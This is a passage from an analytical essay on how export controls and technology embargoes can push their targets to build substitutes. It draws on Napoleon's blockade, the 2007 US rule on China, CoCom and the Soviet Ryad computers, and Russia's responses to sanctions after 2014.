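Drezner concludes that the target of an informal coalition waits for the coalition to fall apart. The main example is the American grain embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their own sales. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew its support. Australia and Canada later increased their sales too. In 1980 the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

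The evidence for the value of international organisations is thinner than the evidence against informal coalitions, because only 24 of the cases had an organisation's support and only 10 had strong cooperation.

When a coalition restricting technology looks likely to collapse, the target has less reason to make concessions. But it also has less reason to pay for a substitute, because it can expect to buy from the coalition's members again before its own factories open. A weak coalition may therefore do little to coerce the target or to provoke it into building a substitute.

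### Supply that the target can't count on

The target may also build a substitute because it doubts that sales will continue. Suppose the restricting state denies nothing, so the target gets its full 100 units a year, but the target sees slightly more than a 30% chance of a complete and permanent cut-off by year 5. Its expected denial is now above the trigger level, so it pays for a substitute. If the cut-off never comes, the target ends up with a total of 1,236 units instead of 1,000, which is a larger backfire than any actual denial in the game produces.

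*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why countries protect themselves before anyone has coerced them, and why a supplier might want to limit its own power. Its main example is financial services such as international payment systems, which become more useful as more firms use them. In the model, each government first sets taxes, subsidies or bans that influence which system its firms use. The dominant country then threatens to cut foreign firms off unless they pay it or change their behaviour. The most it can demand is the difference between what a firm earns with access and what it would earn without.

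In a hypothetical example, a country earns 100 a year with the dominant system. With its own system, it would earn 50 if it has neglected that system, or 70 if its firms have used it enough to improve it. If the country relies on the dominant system, the dominant power can demand 50, leaving it with 50. If it bans the dominant system and develops its own, it keeps 70. It therefore chooses the ban, and the dominant power gets nothing.

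In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, every country bans the dominant system entirely. They call this result extreme, and in their more general model countries only tend to move away from that system.

Both sides would gain if the dominant power could bind itself to demand no more than 20. The other country would then stay, because it would keep 80 rather than 70. An informal promise isn't enough, because the dominant power can break it and demand 50 once the country has neglected its own system. Clayton and colleagues prove that a binding commitment to take a small enough share of the gains makes the dominant power better off. They suggest that international bodies such as the World Trade Organization can provide such a commitment.

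They also find that a supplier's power shrinks quickly once buyers have an alternative. A supplier that controls 95% of an input is in a much stronger position than one that controls 85%, because the additional 10% available elsewhere may be enough to get a medium-sized country through a cut-off. A substitute can therefore remove much of the restricting state's leverage even if it covers only a small part of the target's needs.

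The dominant power in this model wants other countries to depend on it, but a government that wants to keep a technology from a rival's army can't promise to supply it. The case for commitment is stronger for goods the restricting state is willing to sell, such as chips below a control's threshold. If the threshold stayed the same for years, buyers would know which chips they could count on.

### Firms that want to buy and a government that wants to stop

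The governments in that model act for their firms, but firms and governments often want different things. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger ask whether a powerful country should threaten foreign firms or their government. For example, Washington can try to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China by pressuring the Dutch manufacturer ASML or the Dutch government.

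In the model, a small country has two industries that use a powerful country's product. One can't operate without it. The other also uses a rival product, such as Huawei's network equipment, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. The powerful country threatens to withhold its product unless firms drop the rival one.

Suppose the powerful country's product earns each firm in the second industry 6. The rival product earns each firm another 10 if all of them use it, but earns a firm only 4 if no others use it. Once the others have dropped the rival product, a firm that kept it would lose 6 to save 4, so it drops the product too. Each firm has given up 10 to keep 6, because none considered how its own use benefited the others.

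If a government decides for all the firms, complying costs 10 per firm and refusing costs 6, so it refuses. The powerful country can respond by threatening the first industry as well. If losing that industry would cost the government's country another 5 for every firm in the second, refusing costs 11 per firm and the government complies. Clayton and colleagues therefore find that threatening firms works better when the rival product benefits greatly from wide adoption, and that threatening the government works better when another industry has a lot to lose.

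They assume the government is passive when the powerful country threatens firms, so they don't study a government that resists its own firms. But the same failure to count benefits to others can explain why a government and its firms disagree. Domestic chips become more useful as more customers adopt them, partly because programmers write more software for them. Suppose a firm can earn 6 with foreign chips or 4 if it alone switches to domestic ones, but would earn 10 with domestic chips if every firm used them. Each firm keeps buying foreign chips, while the government wants them all to switch.

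The government can force the switch with an import ban, but it could be wrong that domestic chips would earn each firm 10 once everyone had switched. If they would earn each firm only 5, the ban makes the firms poorer. The government might still accept that loss to protect the whole country against a foreign cut-off, which an individual firm has less reason to do.

The claim that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology is plausible for Chinese firms. But their government may respond by pushing them toward domestic chips, because the more willingly they buy foreign ones, the clearer it becomes that they won't switch unless the government makes them.

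### Why American controls keep changing

A target's government would have less to fear if the restricting state kept its rules steady. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, blame the swings in American policy on the cost to American firms. The companies that the United States relies on for its technological lead lose billions of dollars of sales in China because of the controls. They press the government to relent, so the rules alternate between strict and lax.

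Bloomfield and Gordon contrast this with the Cold War, when American controls were broad and companies could do almost nothing to weaken them. Many leading technology firms then depended on government money. In 1960, the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and business paid for 33%. By 2024, the government's share had fallen to 19% and business's share had risen to 75%. NASA and the Defense Department were also the only buyers of semiconductors in the first four years of production, but federal purchases are now less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

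China has become a far more important customer for these firms than their own government. In 2022, Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. In 2025, companies headquartered in China accounted for almost half of Qualcomm's sales. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the chief executives of Nvidia and Micron went too.

The Cold War comparison is good evidence about American firms but weaker evidence about enforcement as a whole, because allied enforcement could be unreliable even when Washington's rules were steady. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) points to mistrust and violations among the allies in CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their controls. Washington was frustrated enough with its allies to impose controls on them, which caused political crises.

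When the rules tighten, the target is warned of what may come and has a reason to build its own technology. When they loosen, it can stockpile equipment and rent advanced chips abroad to get by while it builds. Bloomfield and Gordon note that these swings had reached AI models by June 2026, when the government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to the latest models from the American company Anthropic. Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, Anthropic in effect had to shut the models off everywhere, and it lost sales well beyond China. The government restored access 18 days later. An article in Lawfare argues that foreign users facing such bans will sensibly look for alternatives, and that the easiest to get are open models from China.

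Policy may become even less predictable. Esposito and Sergi's *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (2026) describes a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry, where the parties had once agreed.

Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the industries hurt by them. Firms that expected the credits to make up for lost sales would have less reason to oppose the controls. The credits would also protect their incentive to do research, which falls when they can sell to fewer customers.

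One objection is that chip factories are already working at full capacity, so Nvidia can sell to somebody else any chip it can't sell to China. The controls would then lower prices and profits but not output or innovation. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that output may not change in the short run, but reply that companies plan their research around the market they expect in the long run. They add that economists have strong evidence that larger markets lead the most productive firms to invest more in invention, and infer that controls reduce this investment by shrinking the market. The inference is reasonable, but it is not direct evidence, and the CSIS study of thirty firms found no harm to innovation.

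Another objection is that the credits would be a gift to some of the world's richest companies, which have no right to payment for obeying the law. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that this has some force, but answer that the controls defeat their own purpose if they weaken the American lead. They add that past research subsidies show a government can raise research spending without simply adding to profits.

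The size of the credits is a harder problem. If controls cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales a quarter, that one company would lose $32 billion a year. A credit that covered only part of the lost profit would leave it with a reason to lobby for Chinese sales, and a company sure of its credit could take the money and lobby anyway.

Even if the credits worked, they would mainly help a state that wants to deny as much as it can, because they would make strict rules easier to keep. They would do less for a state that wants to stay below the trigger level, because that state must convince the target that sales will continue. American firms' opposition to tighter rules is one of the few reasons a Chinese buyer has to believe this, and the credits would weaken that opposition.

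## Two natural experiments: the Napoleonic blockade and the 2007 US rule on China

The announcement of a ban and the shortage it causes usually come together. But in two cases that economists have studied, Napoleon's blockade of British goods and a 2007 American rule on exports to China, an accident of war or rule-drafting cut off some regions or firms from foreign supply much more than others.

### British yarn and French spinners

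In the middle of the 18th century, Britain and France each spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year. British inventors then built machines that let one worker spin many threads at once. By 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, an early type of these machines, and France had 900.

To protect this lead, Britain prohibited the export of spinning machines and the emigration of engineers and skilled workers until 1843. Some of the technology reached France anyway, because French officials sent industrial spies and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, and a mill owner in Toulouse hired 12 engineers from Britain. But according to Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2015), the French got blueprints without wide access to the practical knowledge that workers gain by running the machines. French spinners also had to compete with British yarn,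 which Britain sold freely. When the blockade began, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

In 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods, including cotton yarn, hoping to weaken Britain by taking away its customers. The ban came from the buyer's side, like Beijing's later limits on Nvidia's H20, and he didn't mean it to create a French cotton industry. He disliked cotton because the raw fibre had to come by sea. In 1810 he put high tariffs on it and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead.

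Historians still argue about how well the blockade worked. *The worldwide economic impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars* contrasts Eli Heckscher, who stressed smuggling and corruption, with François Crouzet, who argued that the blockade did damage Britain. Juhász's study relies on the blockade having worked much better in some places than in others. She traced smuggling routes using *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper that recorded voyages between Britain and continental ports.

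French troops guarded the Empire's coast well, so most British goods had to come in overland from neighbouring countries. In the north, smugglers worked from Gothenburg in Sweden and from Helgoland, an island in the North Sea. French troops could shut them out whenever they weren't fighting elsewhere. In the south, Britain held Gibraltar and Malta and controlled the sea, and from 1808 a Spanish revolt against French rule opened the whole Iberian peninsula to British traders. British exports to northern Europe fell by about two-thirds from their peak, while exports to the Mediterranean quadrupled.

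Yarn that had once crossed the Channel now reached northern France by way of Spain or Germany. Juhász measured the effective distance to London from each French department (an administrative district), counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land because shipping was cheaper. The average rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, with the largest increase in the north-west and the smallest in the south-east.

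Between 1803 and 1812, the Empire's machine-spinning capacity grew from 380,000 spindles (the rods on which a machine twists thread) to about 1.4 million, with most of the growth in the north. In 1803 the two departments with the most spindles were near Lyon. By 1812 they were Seine-Maritime and Nord, close to the Channel. Every department along the Spanish border lost capacity, and officials there reported that modern firms were going bankrupt. Departments whose trade route to London lengthened more tended to gain more capacity. The estimated difference between departments at the 25th and 75th percentiles of that increase in distance is about as large as the average department's entire capacity in 1812.

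The war could have favoured the north for some other reason, so Juhász also checked wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new machines, and did not find the same pattern. The cost of raw cotton rose sharply, but by similar amounts in the north and the south. The number of machines per worker didn't vary with distance either, which is evidence against the idea that a labour shortage led northern firms to mechanise.

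The decree applied equally in Lille and Toulouse, but spinners in the two cities faced very different competition. In the northern department of Eure, yarn cost two to three times the pre-blockade London price, enough for local firms to make a profit. Southern officials complained that demand had collapsed, and some blamed foreign yarn. French firms built a substitute where British yarn had become scarce, but the decree alone did little for firms elsewhere.

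That result is strong evidence about private firms with a cheap substitute. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, so a firm could wait until yarn became expensive and then buy machines. A chip factory takes years to build, so its funders have to act on a forecast. The blockade is therefore weak evidence of how a government responds to an announcement, especially since Napoleon's government was not trying to help the cotton industry.

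### What remained after the blockade

The old trade routes reopened when the wars ended, but French spinning didn't move back south. For each additional spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Southern departments lost spindles even as the national industry grew, which would be surprising if British technology had simply been spreading slowly across the country. In 1840, firms also produced more per worker in departments where the blockade had concentrated spinning. Juhász reads this as a sign that neighbouring firms learned from each other.

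Industry as a whole produced more per head in the protected departments in 1860, but the difference was no longer detectable in 1896. Juhász (2018), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, also dates the end of the effect to the second half of the century. The instrument used to estimate these long-run figures is below the usual statistical threshold for strength, so their direction is more reliable than their exact size.

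France also kept tariffs on British cotton goods after 1815, so the industry never returned to open competition, and only the difference in protection between regions disappeared. Juhász answers that France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars but was a net exporter by the end of the blockade, and that cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports in 1828. A harder problem is that a comparison between regions can't show how much France gained in total, because some of the northern mills might otherwise have opened in the south. The best evidence of a national gain is that, as late as 1850, only Belgium among France's continental neighbours had a comparable industry, and Belgium had been part of the Empire.

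Britain's ban on exporting machines seems to have worked best while Britain was also selling yarn. French engineers could copy a machine, but cheap British yarn left them few customers to practise on. Since 2022, Washington has at times done the same, licensing some AI chips for China while withholding the machines that make them.

In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász is cautious about drawing lessons for today. Multinational firms now move technology and people around the world easily, so a poorer country may catch up quickly without protection. But export controls are meant to stop that movement, so a country under strict controls is closer to the position of France in 1800 than most developing countries are.

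### The 2007 rule and its accidental comparison group

On 19 June 2007 the US Commerce Department issued the China Military Catch-All Rule. Exporters could previously send certain dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to China without a licence. They now needed one if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put the goods to military use. Many exporters, especially small ones, couldn't work out which Chinese firms had ties to the army, so they stopped selling rather than risk a fine. The rule also let trusted Chinese buyers apply for approval in advance, but most could not meet the conditions.

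The July 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 customs categories. After companies objected, officials reviewed the list, considering the goods' military usefulness, how much American firms exported and whether other countries sold the same goods. They dropped 18 and kept 59. Jet engines, computer-controlled lathes and lasers stayed on the list, while multimeters and some textile machinery came off.

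Liu and colleagues studied about 10,000 Chinese firms. They compared affected firms, which had imported from any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007, with firms that had imported only from the 18 dropped categories. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. If research spending rose from 100 to 180 at affected firms and from 100 to 130 at the others, the estimated effect of the rule would be 50. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Their research and patenting moved together before 2007, which makes the assumption plausible.

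The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers didn't fill the gap, as critics of the rule had expected them to. By this measure, the rule denied the firms more than half of the controlled goods they had been importing.

Meanwhile the affected firms did more research. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1%, and applications on other subjects also rose, by 41.6%, so the firms did more than look for replacements. These increases started from a low base. Only 12% of the firms applied for any patent in a typical year before the rule, and the 41.3% increase amounts to roughly one more application a year for every ten firms.

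The rule also seems to have spurred innovation by Chinese firms that made similar goods. Their applications for related patents rose by 361%, from about 0.02 per supplier a year to about 0.09, while their other patenting hardly changed. This result is the most striking in the study but the least secure, because the numbers are small and Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices that exist only from 2014. They assumed that firms selling to affected importers in 2014 had also supplied them before 2007. A firm that developed a substitute after the rule and won customers with it would therefore count as an old supplier, while a firm that tried and failed would probably not appear at all. That would make the suppliers look more inventive than they were.

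### How well the findings hold up

The firms that imported controlled goods may have differed from other firms in ways that also affect research, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other methods. One paired each affected firm with an unaffected firm of similar size, growth and research history. The other, synthetic difference-in-differences, gave more weight to comparison firms and years that tracked the affected firms closely before the rule. The table shows which increases remained statistically significant.

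| Outcome at affected firms | Main estimate | With paired firms | With the synthetic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | +49.1% | Not significant | Significant |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | Significant | Not significant |
| Patents related to controlled goods | +65.1% | Significant | Weakly significant |
| Active inventors | +30.4% | Significant | Weakly significant |

The increase in research spending disappears in one test and the increase in total patents in the other. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses in the synthetic test to its much smaller sample, though the estimate for all patents also halves. The increases in related patents and inventors hold up in both tests, so the claim that the rule spurred research on the controlled goods is better supported than the usually quoted 49.1% figure.

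Firms might also have applied for patents on copied foreign technology. To check, Liu and colleagues counted only applications that the Chinese patent office later granted, since it has to reject inventions that are already known. The number of granted applications also rose.

The Chinese state may also have developed the listed goods without the rule, since officials kept the goods with the greatest military value on the list, and the state had the most reason to develop those. Private firms account for the response, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely, but the sample has too few state-owned firms to show whether they behaved differently.

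The comparison group may also have reacted to American policy. Its goods were on the draft list for almost a year, which could have led importers to look for alternatives. If so, the method subtracts their response, and the study understates the total effect of the rule and of the threat before it. The study mostly measures how firms that lost their supplies responded, compared with firms that were only threatened with losing them.

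More patents also don't mean more capability. Affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% compared with the other firms, so up to 2013 they did more research but were slightly smaller. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. They also have no data on how much the affected firms bought from Chinese suppliers before and after the rule, so they can't check whether domestic goods made up for the lost imports.

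The study therefore shows that the rule spurred innovation, but not that it backfired. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) goes further and presents the research, which Wen co-authored, as a warning that export controls may backfire. They may, but this case is a poor example of the danger critics of partial restriction have in mind, because the rule was not leaky for the firms that bought the controlled goods. In the game above, a target that permanently lost 55% of its supply and built a substitute ended up with 686 units instead of 1,000. China might have done better, but it would have had to replace a great deal of lost supply.

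### What a country stops learning

A study of patents and research budgets doesn't measure how much less firms learn when foreign goods stop arriving. Ma and colleagues include this loss in the model of *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, where a country's technology in each industry improves through its own research and through foreign research that arrives with imports. An export control drives foreign competitors out of the target's market, which makes research more profitable for the target's own firms but reduces what they learn from abroad.

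Ma and colleagues measure this learning by how often patents in one country cite patents from another. Countries may trade more because they already share technology, so they looked at changes in trade that had other causes, such as better aircraft, which helped some pairs of countries more than others. They estimate that 10% more imports lead to about 3% more citations.

They then simulate American controls as a 30% tax on exports to China in six dual-use industries. In computers and electronics, the model implies the tax would cut American sales by about three-quarters relative to other sellers', making it roughly as severe as the 2007 rule.

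| Industry | China's research | China's technology | US research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +0.8% | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| Rubber and plastics | 0.0% | −1.2% | −0.5% |
| Computers and electronics | −1.2% | −2.2% | −1.1% |
| Electrical equipment | 0.0% | −1.1% | −1.0% |
| Machinery | +0.4% | −0.7% | −2.0% |
| Ships, trains and aircraft | +7.2% | +0.8% | −4.2% |

China's research rises clearly in three of the six industries, but its technology improves in only one. In computers and electronics, its research falls as well. American firms do less research in all six because they have lost customers. Real income falls by 0.39% in China and by 0.06% in the United States. China would lose 0.42% if its research stayed the same, so the extra research offsets only about a fourteenth of the loss. In the 2026 version of the paper, Ma and colleagues check the model against actual American controls on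 China and again find that the controls slow technical progress in both countries.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that imports carry knowledge. In a simplified version with two identical countries, Ma and colleagues prove that a control lowers the target's technology if trade carries knowledge and raises it if trade doesn't. The evidence for learning through trade is good in general, but citations measure it imperfectly, because a Chinese engineer can cite an American patent without buying the American machine. The main version of the model also assumes that a given percentage rise in imports increases learning by the same percentage for all goods, though the results change little when Ma and colleagues let this vary by industry.

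### Why research can rise while technology falls

Suppose that a target's technology improves by 10 points a year, 4 from its own research and 6 from what it learns through imports. If a control raises the contribution from research by half, to 6, and halves the contribution from imports, to 3, the total falls to 9. The target's own innovation, as measured by patents, would rise by 50% even though its technology improved more slowly.

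Liu and colleagues compare two groups of Chinese firms, so their estimate leaves out any harm that affects both equally. In the model of Ma and colleagues, China's technology also declines in all the industries that the simulated control doesn't cover, because industries learn from each other. Some of that loss would fall on the comparison firms, and Liu and colleagues' estimate would miss it.

The estimates differ, however, on how much Chinese research increases. The model's largest increase is 7.2%, whereas Liu and colleagues found 49.1% among affected firms. Part of the gap arises because the model covers whole industries, including many firms that the controls don't affect. But the model may also understate the research response, in which case it overstates China's loss.

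Evidence on tariffs supports the idea that much of the spur to innovation comes from a protected home market. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that American import tariffs reduced Chinese patent filings and made Chinese patents less similar to recent American ones. Tariffs took customers away from Chinese firms, while an export control gives Chinese suppliers customers who used to buy abroad, so the two policies can push Chinese research in opposite directions.

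A review by Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik concludes that controls lead to compensating responses, including redirected innovation, but that their net effects are uncertain. The example suggests one source of that uncertainty. If 6 of the 10 points had come from the target's own research and only 4 from imports, the same control would have raised the total to 11. A country that already does most of its own research is therefore more likely to gain from being cut off than one that depends on foreign suppliers for know-how.

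The kind of good restricted matters for the same reason. Buying British yarn taught a French spinner little about spinning, so Napoleon's ban deprived France of hardly any knowledge and gave its mills a market. The 2007 US rule covered machine tools, lasers and measuring instruments, and engineers learn a good deal from using such equipment. Britain's own controls had applied to machines and skilled workers, from which the French could have learned.

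## Denying technology to Moscow: CoCom and the sanctions on Russia since 2014

The Soviet Union faced an embargo on foreign machines for much longer than France did. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan and most NATO countries belonged to it. CoCom was informal because some governments didn't want to draw attention to their discrimination against Soviet trade. Its members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods their firms could not sell to the bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machines and equipment for power stations. They disbanded it in 1994.

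CoCom was designed to restrict only some trade. Førland (1991) points out in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* that almost any good can help a country fight a war, so governments that thought the Kremlin was bent on expansion should logically have cut off all trade. West European governments did not go that far, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences.

The United States wanted longer export-control lists, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. It had also begun to worry less about finished goods than about the knowledge of how to make them, which a Pentagon task force had called the real danger in 1976. Such knowledge is harder than goods to classify as civilian or military. The task force even wanted controls on ordinary commercial computers because it believed that using them would prepare the Soviet Union to exploit advanced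 technology.

### Exceptions, theft and quarrels among allies

A CoCom member could ask for an exception if a listed good had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach the army. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions a year, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably made Soviet missiles more accurate. As Washington sought more exceptions for its own firms, its allies sought more for theirs. Soviet buyers could also go through countries outside CoCom, and détente widened that route too, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

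Some firms broke CoCom's rules. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had turned Soviet buyers away until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment, which removed its reason to comply.

The Soviet Union also stole a great deal of Western technology. In 1963 the KGB created Directorate T to acquire it, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were collecting it around the world. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the country possessed. That figure covers only technology the Soviet Union already had, so it doesn't show what share of the technology it wanted got past the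 embargo.

The worst quarrel among the allies came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Washington imposed sanctions on Moscow and applied them to European firms, several of which had contracts to help build a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, whose country lost jobs as a result, complained of being wounded by a friend. European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil the contracts, and the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union.

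CoCom was the kind of informal coalition that Drezner found targets could outwait, yet it lasted 45 years. The Soviet Union could buy through gaps in the controls but could never count on the whole system collapsing. If the game above is a good guide, that should have given Moscow a strong reason to build its own supply.

### Copying IBM

Soviet engineers had a modern computer running in 1951, before anyone else in continental Europe, but they then fell behind. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) attributes the initial lag to choice. Western Europe and Japan accepted American dominance of the industry and learned from American firms, while the Soviet government wanted an independent capability and kept its distance. It also saw computers mainly as machines for scientific calculation, so it invested little in the record-keeping uses that were creating a mass market in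 the United States. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 units of the M-20, an important early computer, and its transistor version in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 machines of its 1400 series in three.

The leadership changed its mind during the 1960s, as growth slowed and central planners had more trouble controlling the economy. Soviet officials came to see computers as a way to rescue planning without political reform. Military worries played a smaller part. The embargo therefore didn't provoke the programme, at least on Goodman's account.

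The first Soviet attempt at a family of compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, probably produced no more than 1,000 machines between 1965 and 1972. IBM had built more than 35,000 of its System/360 computers by 1970. In 1967 Moscow announced a new family, called Ryad, and later recruited five East European allies to help. The partners decided to copy the System/360's basic design. A computer that used the same instructions could run the programs that IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars writing.

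CoCom could do little to stop this kind of copying. IBM had published much of the documentation, several East European countries had legally bought smaller System/360 machines, and thousands of other customers had the software. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that technical information, both public and secret, helped the designers more than captured hardware did.

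The copying worked, but slowly and unevenly. An East German model ran IBM's operating system without changes, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on one of the Soviet models. The designers hadn't reproduced IBM's circuits and often had to find their own ways of carrying out the same instructions. The project took about as long as IBM had needed to develop the originals. The first Ryad computers went into production in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation, the System/370, which Soviet designers then set out to copy.

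The CIA put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15 years. Copying IBM let the bloc's designers avoid the risk of choosing a bad design, but it meant they had to wait for IBM's next one.

### How much of the lag the embargo caused

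By the late 1970s, the Soviet Union was making more computers than it could support. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, so its managers had little reason to supply good printers and disk drives, and even less to look after customers after delivery. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. Goodman cites a farming institute in Uzbekistan that had kept its Ryad computer for three years in a room without air conditioning. The machine overheated and broke down, and the institute used it for three hours a day instead of the prescribed fifteen.

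In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) offer a rough test of whether export controls held back Soviet innovation. Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, but the technological gap between the Soviet Union and the United States didn't close in between. They also report that studies designed to measure the effect of the controls found no substantial evidence of one. They conclude that a country whose system can't use foreign technology to innovate won't innovate any less without it.

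That claim is too strong for weapons. A country can use a grinding machine to improve its missiles even if it never learns to design a better one. Ten years of partial relaxation is also a weak test, since new technology takes years to spread through an economy.

Most of the higher estimates of the embargo's effect concern microelectronics. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Using documents from a KGB defector, the Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The 10–12 year figure is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate, and the Pentagon had an interest in showing that leaks were dangerous. The economist Philip Hanson, the leading authority on the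 subject, was more cautious and thought the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development.

The embargo could also have held back Soviet computers indirectly, because CoCom restricted the machines that make chips. The CIA blamed some of the Ryad computers' troubles on the weak Soviet microelectronics industry. The Soviet Union smuggled in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chipmaking equipment, but the records of what it stole don't show what the embargo kept out. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of that missing equipment from those of central planning.

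The Soviet case is still a useful check on the backfire argument, because the Soviet Union didn't end up ahead even though the controls leaked badly and it strongly wanted technological independence. In the game above, a substitute that adds 40 units a year lets a restriction backfire at any denial below 23.6%. If poor management means that the same factories add only 10 useful units, the limit falls to 5.9%. Leaks may also have weakened the incentive to invent, since stealing a proven design was safer for a Soviet manager than developing a new one. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that the Soviet chemical industry stayed dependent on foreign suppliers even after importing whole factories, and that the Soviet record is a poor basis for predicting China, whose firms have been far better at absorbing foreign technology.

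### What Russia built after 2014

Western governments imposed new restrictions on Moscow after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Most targeted state-owned or politically connected firms, many of which were cut off from foreign borrowing. Russia's growth slowed to 0.7% in 2014 and its economy shrank by 3.7% in 2015, but the price of oil collapsed at the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions and Russia's Economy* (2017) reports that the effects of the sanctions are difficult to separate from those of the oil price.

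The limited measures gave Russia almost eight years to prepare for the much broader sanctions of 2022. Its clearest success was in payment cards. When Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in March 2014, the government set up a national processing system, moved domestic card payments onto it and launched its own card, Mir, in 2015. After Visa and Mastercard left Russia in 2022, their cards issued by Russian banks still worked inside the country. Those cards stopped working abroad, and few foreign banks accept Mir.

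Russia's central bank also built a substitute for SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, because Western politicians had talked in 2014 of cutting Russia off from it. The substitute was ready when the European Union removed several Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022, but few foreign banks had joined it, so it was much more useful for payments inside Russia than for trade.

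Like domestic chips, both systems become more useful as more people use them. Russia needed mostly software and rules to build them. It could order every domestic bank to join, but not foreign banks.

In August 2014 Moscow banned imports of most meat, dairy products, fruit and vegetables from the countries that had imposed sanctions on it. Russian farms replaced much of the imported pork and poultry, though prices rose for a time. Production of both had already been growing for years with the help of subsidies and import quotas, so those policies account for part of the success. Farms still relied on foreign seed and breeding stock.

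Russia had less success replacing large gas turbines, which it couldn't make reliably. In 2017 the German company Siemens found that turbines it had sold for a power station in southern Russia had been moved to Crimea, in breach of its contract. A Russian-designed replacement broke down in testing that December. In electronics, Russian firms designed their own processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but this only shifted their dependence to another foreign supplier, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which manufactured the chips. TSMC stopped making them after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

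### Subsidies for the firms under sanctions

A state can also respond by protecting the firms that sanctions target. In *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost*, Nigmatulina (2022) used data on more than 600,000 Russian firms to compare those sanctioned between 2014 and 2020 with the rest. The sanctioned firms gained 35% more capital and 21% more revenue relative to the others, because the state gave its favoured firms more in subsidies, government contracts and loans than the sanctions had cost them.

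The size of the gain is uncertain. Nigmatulina estimated the increase in capital for firms that lost access to inputs at 16.3% in an earlier version and at 38% in a draft of May 2023. The estimated effect is positive in every version.

Sanctions can strengthen firms relative to others without making them grow. Keerati's *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions* also found that American financial sanctions strengthened their targets compared with other Russian firms, but only because the targets shrank less. The sanctions stopped the targets' new foreign borrowing and hurt firms that weren't on the list. Whether the targets grow or just shrink less, the country as a whole can lose, because money that protects a state company can't go to a more productive private one.

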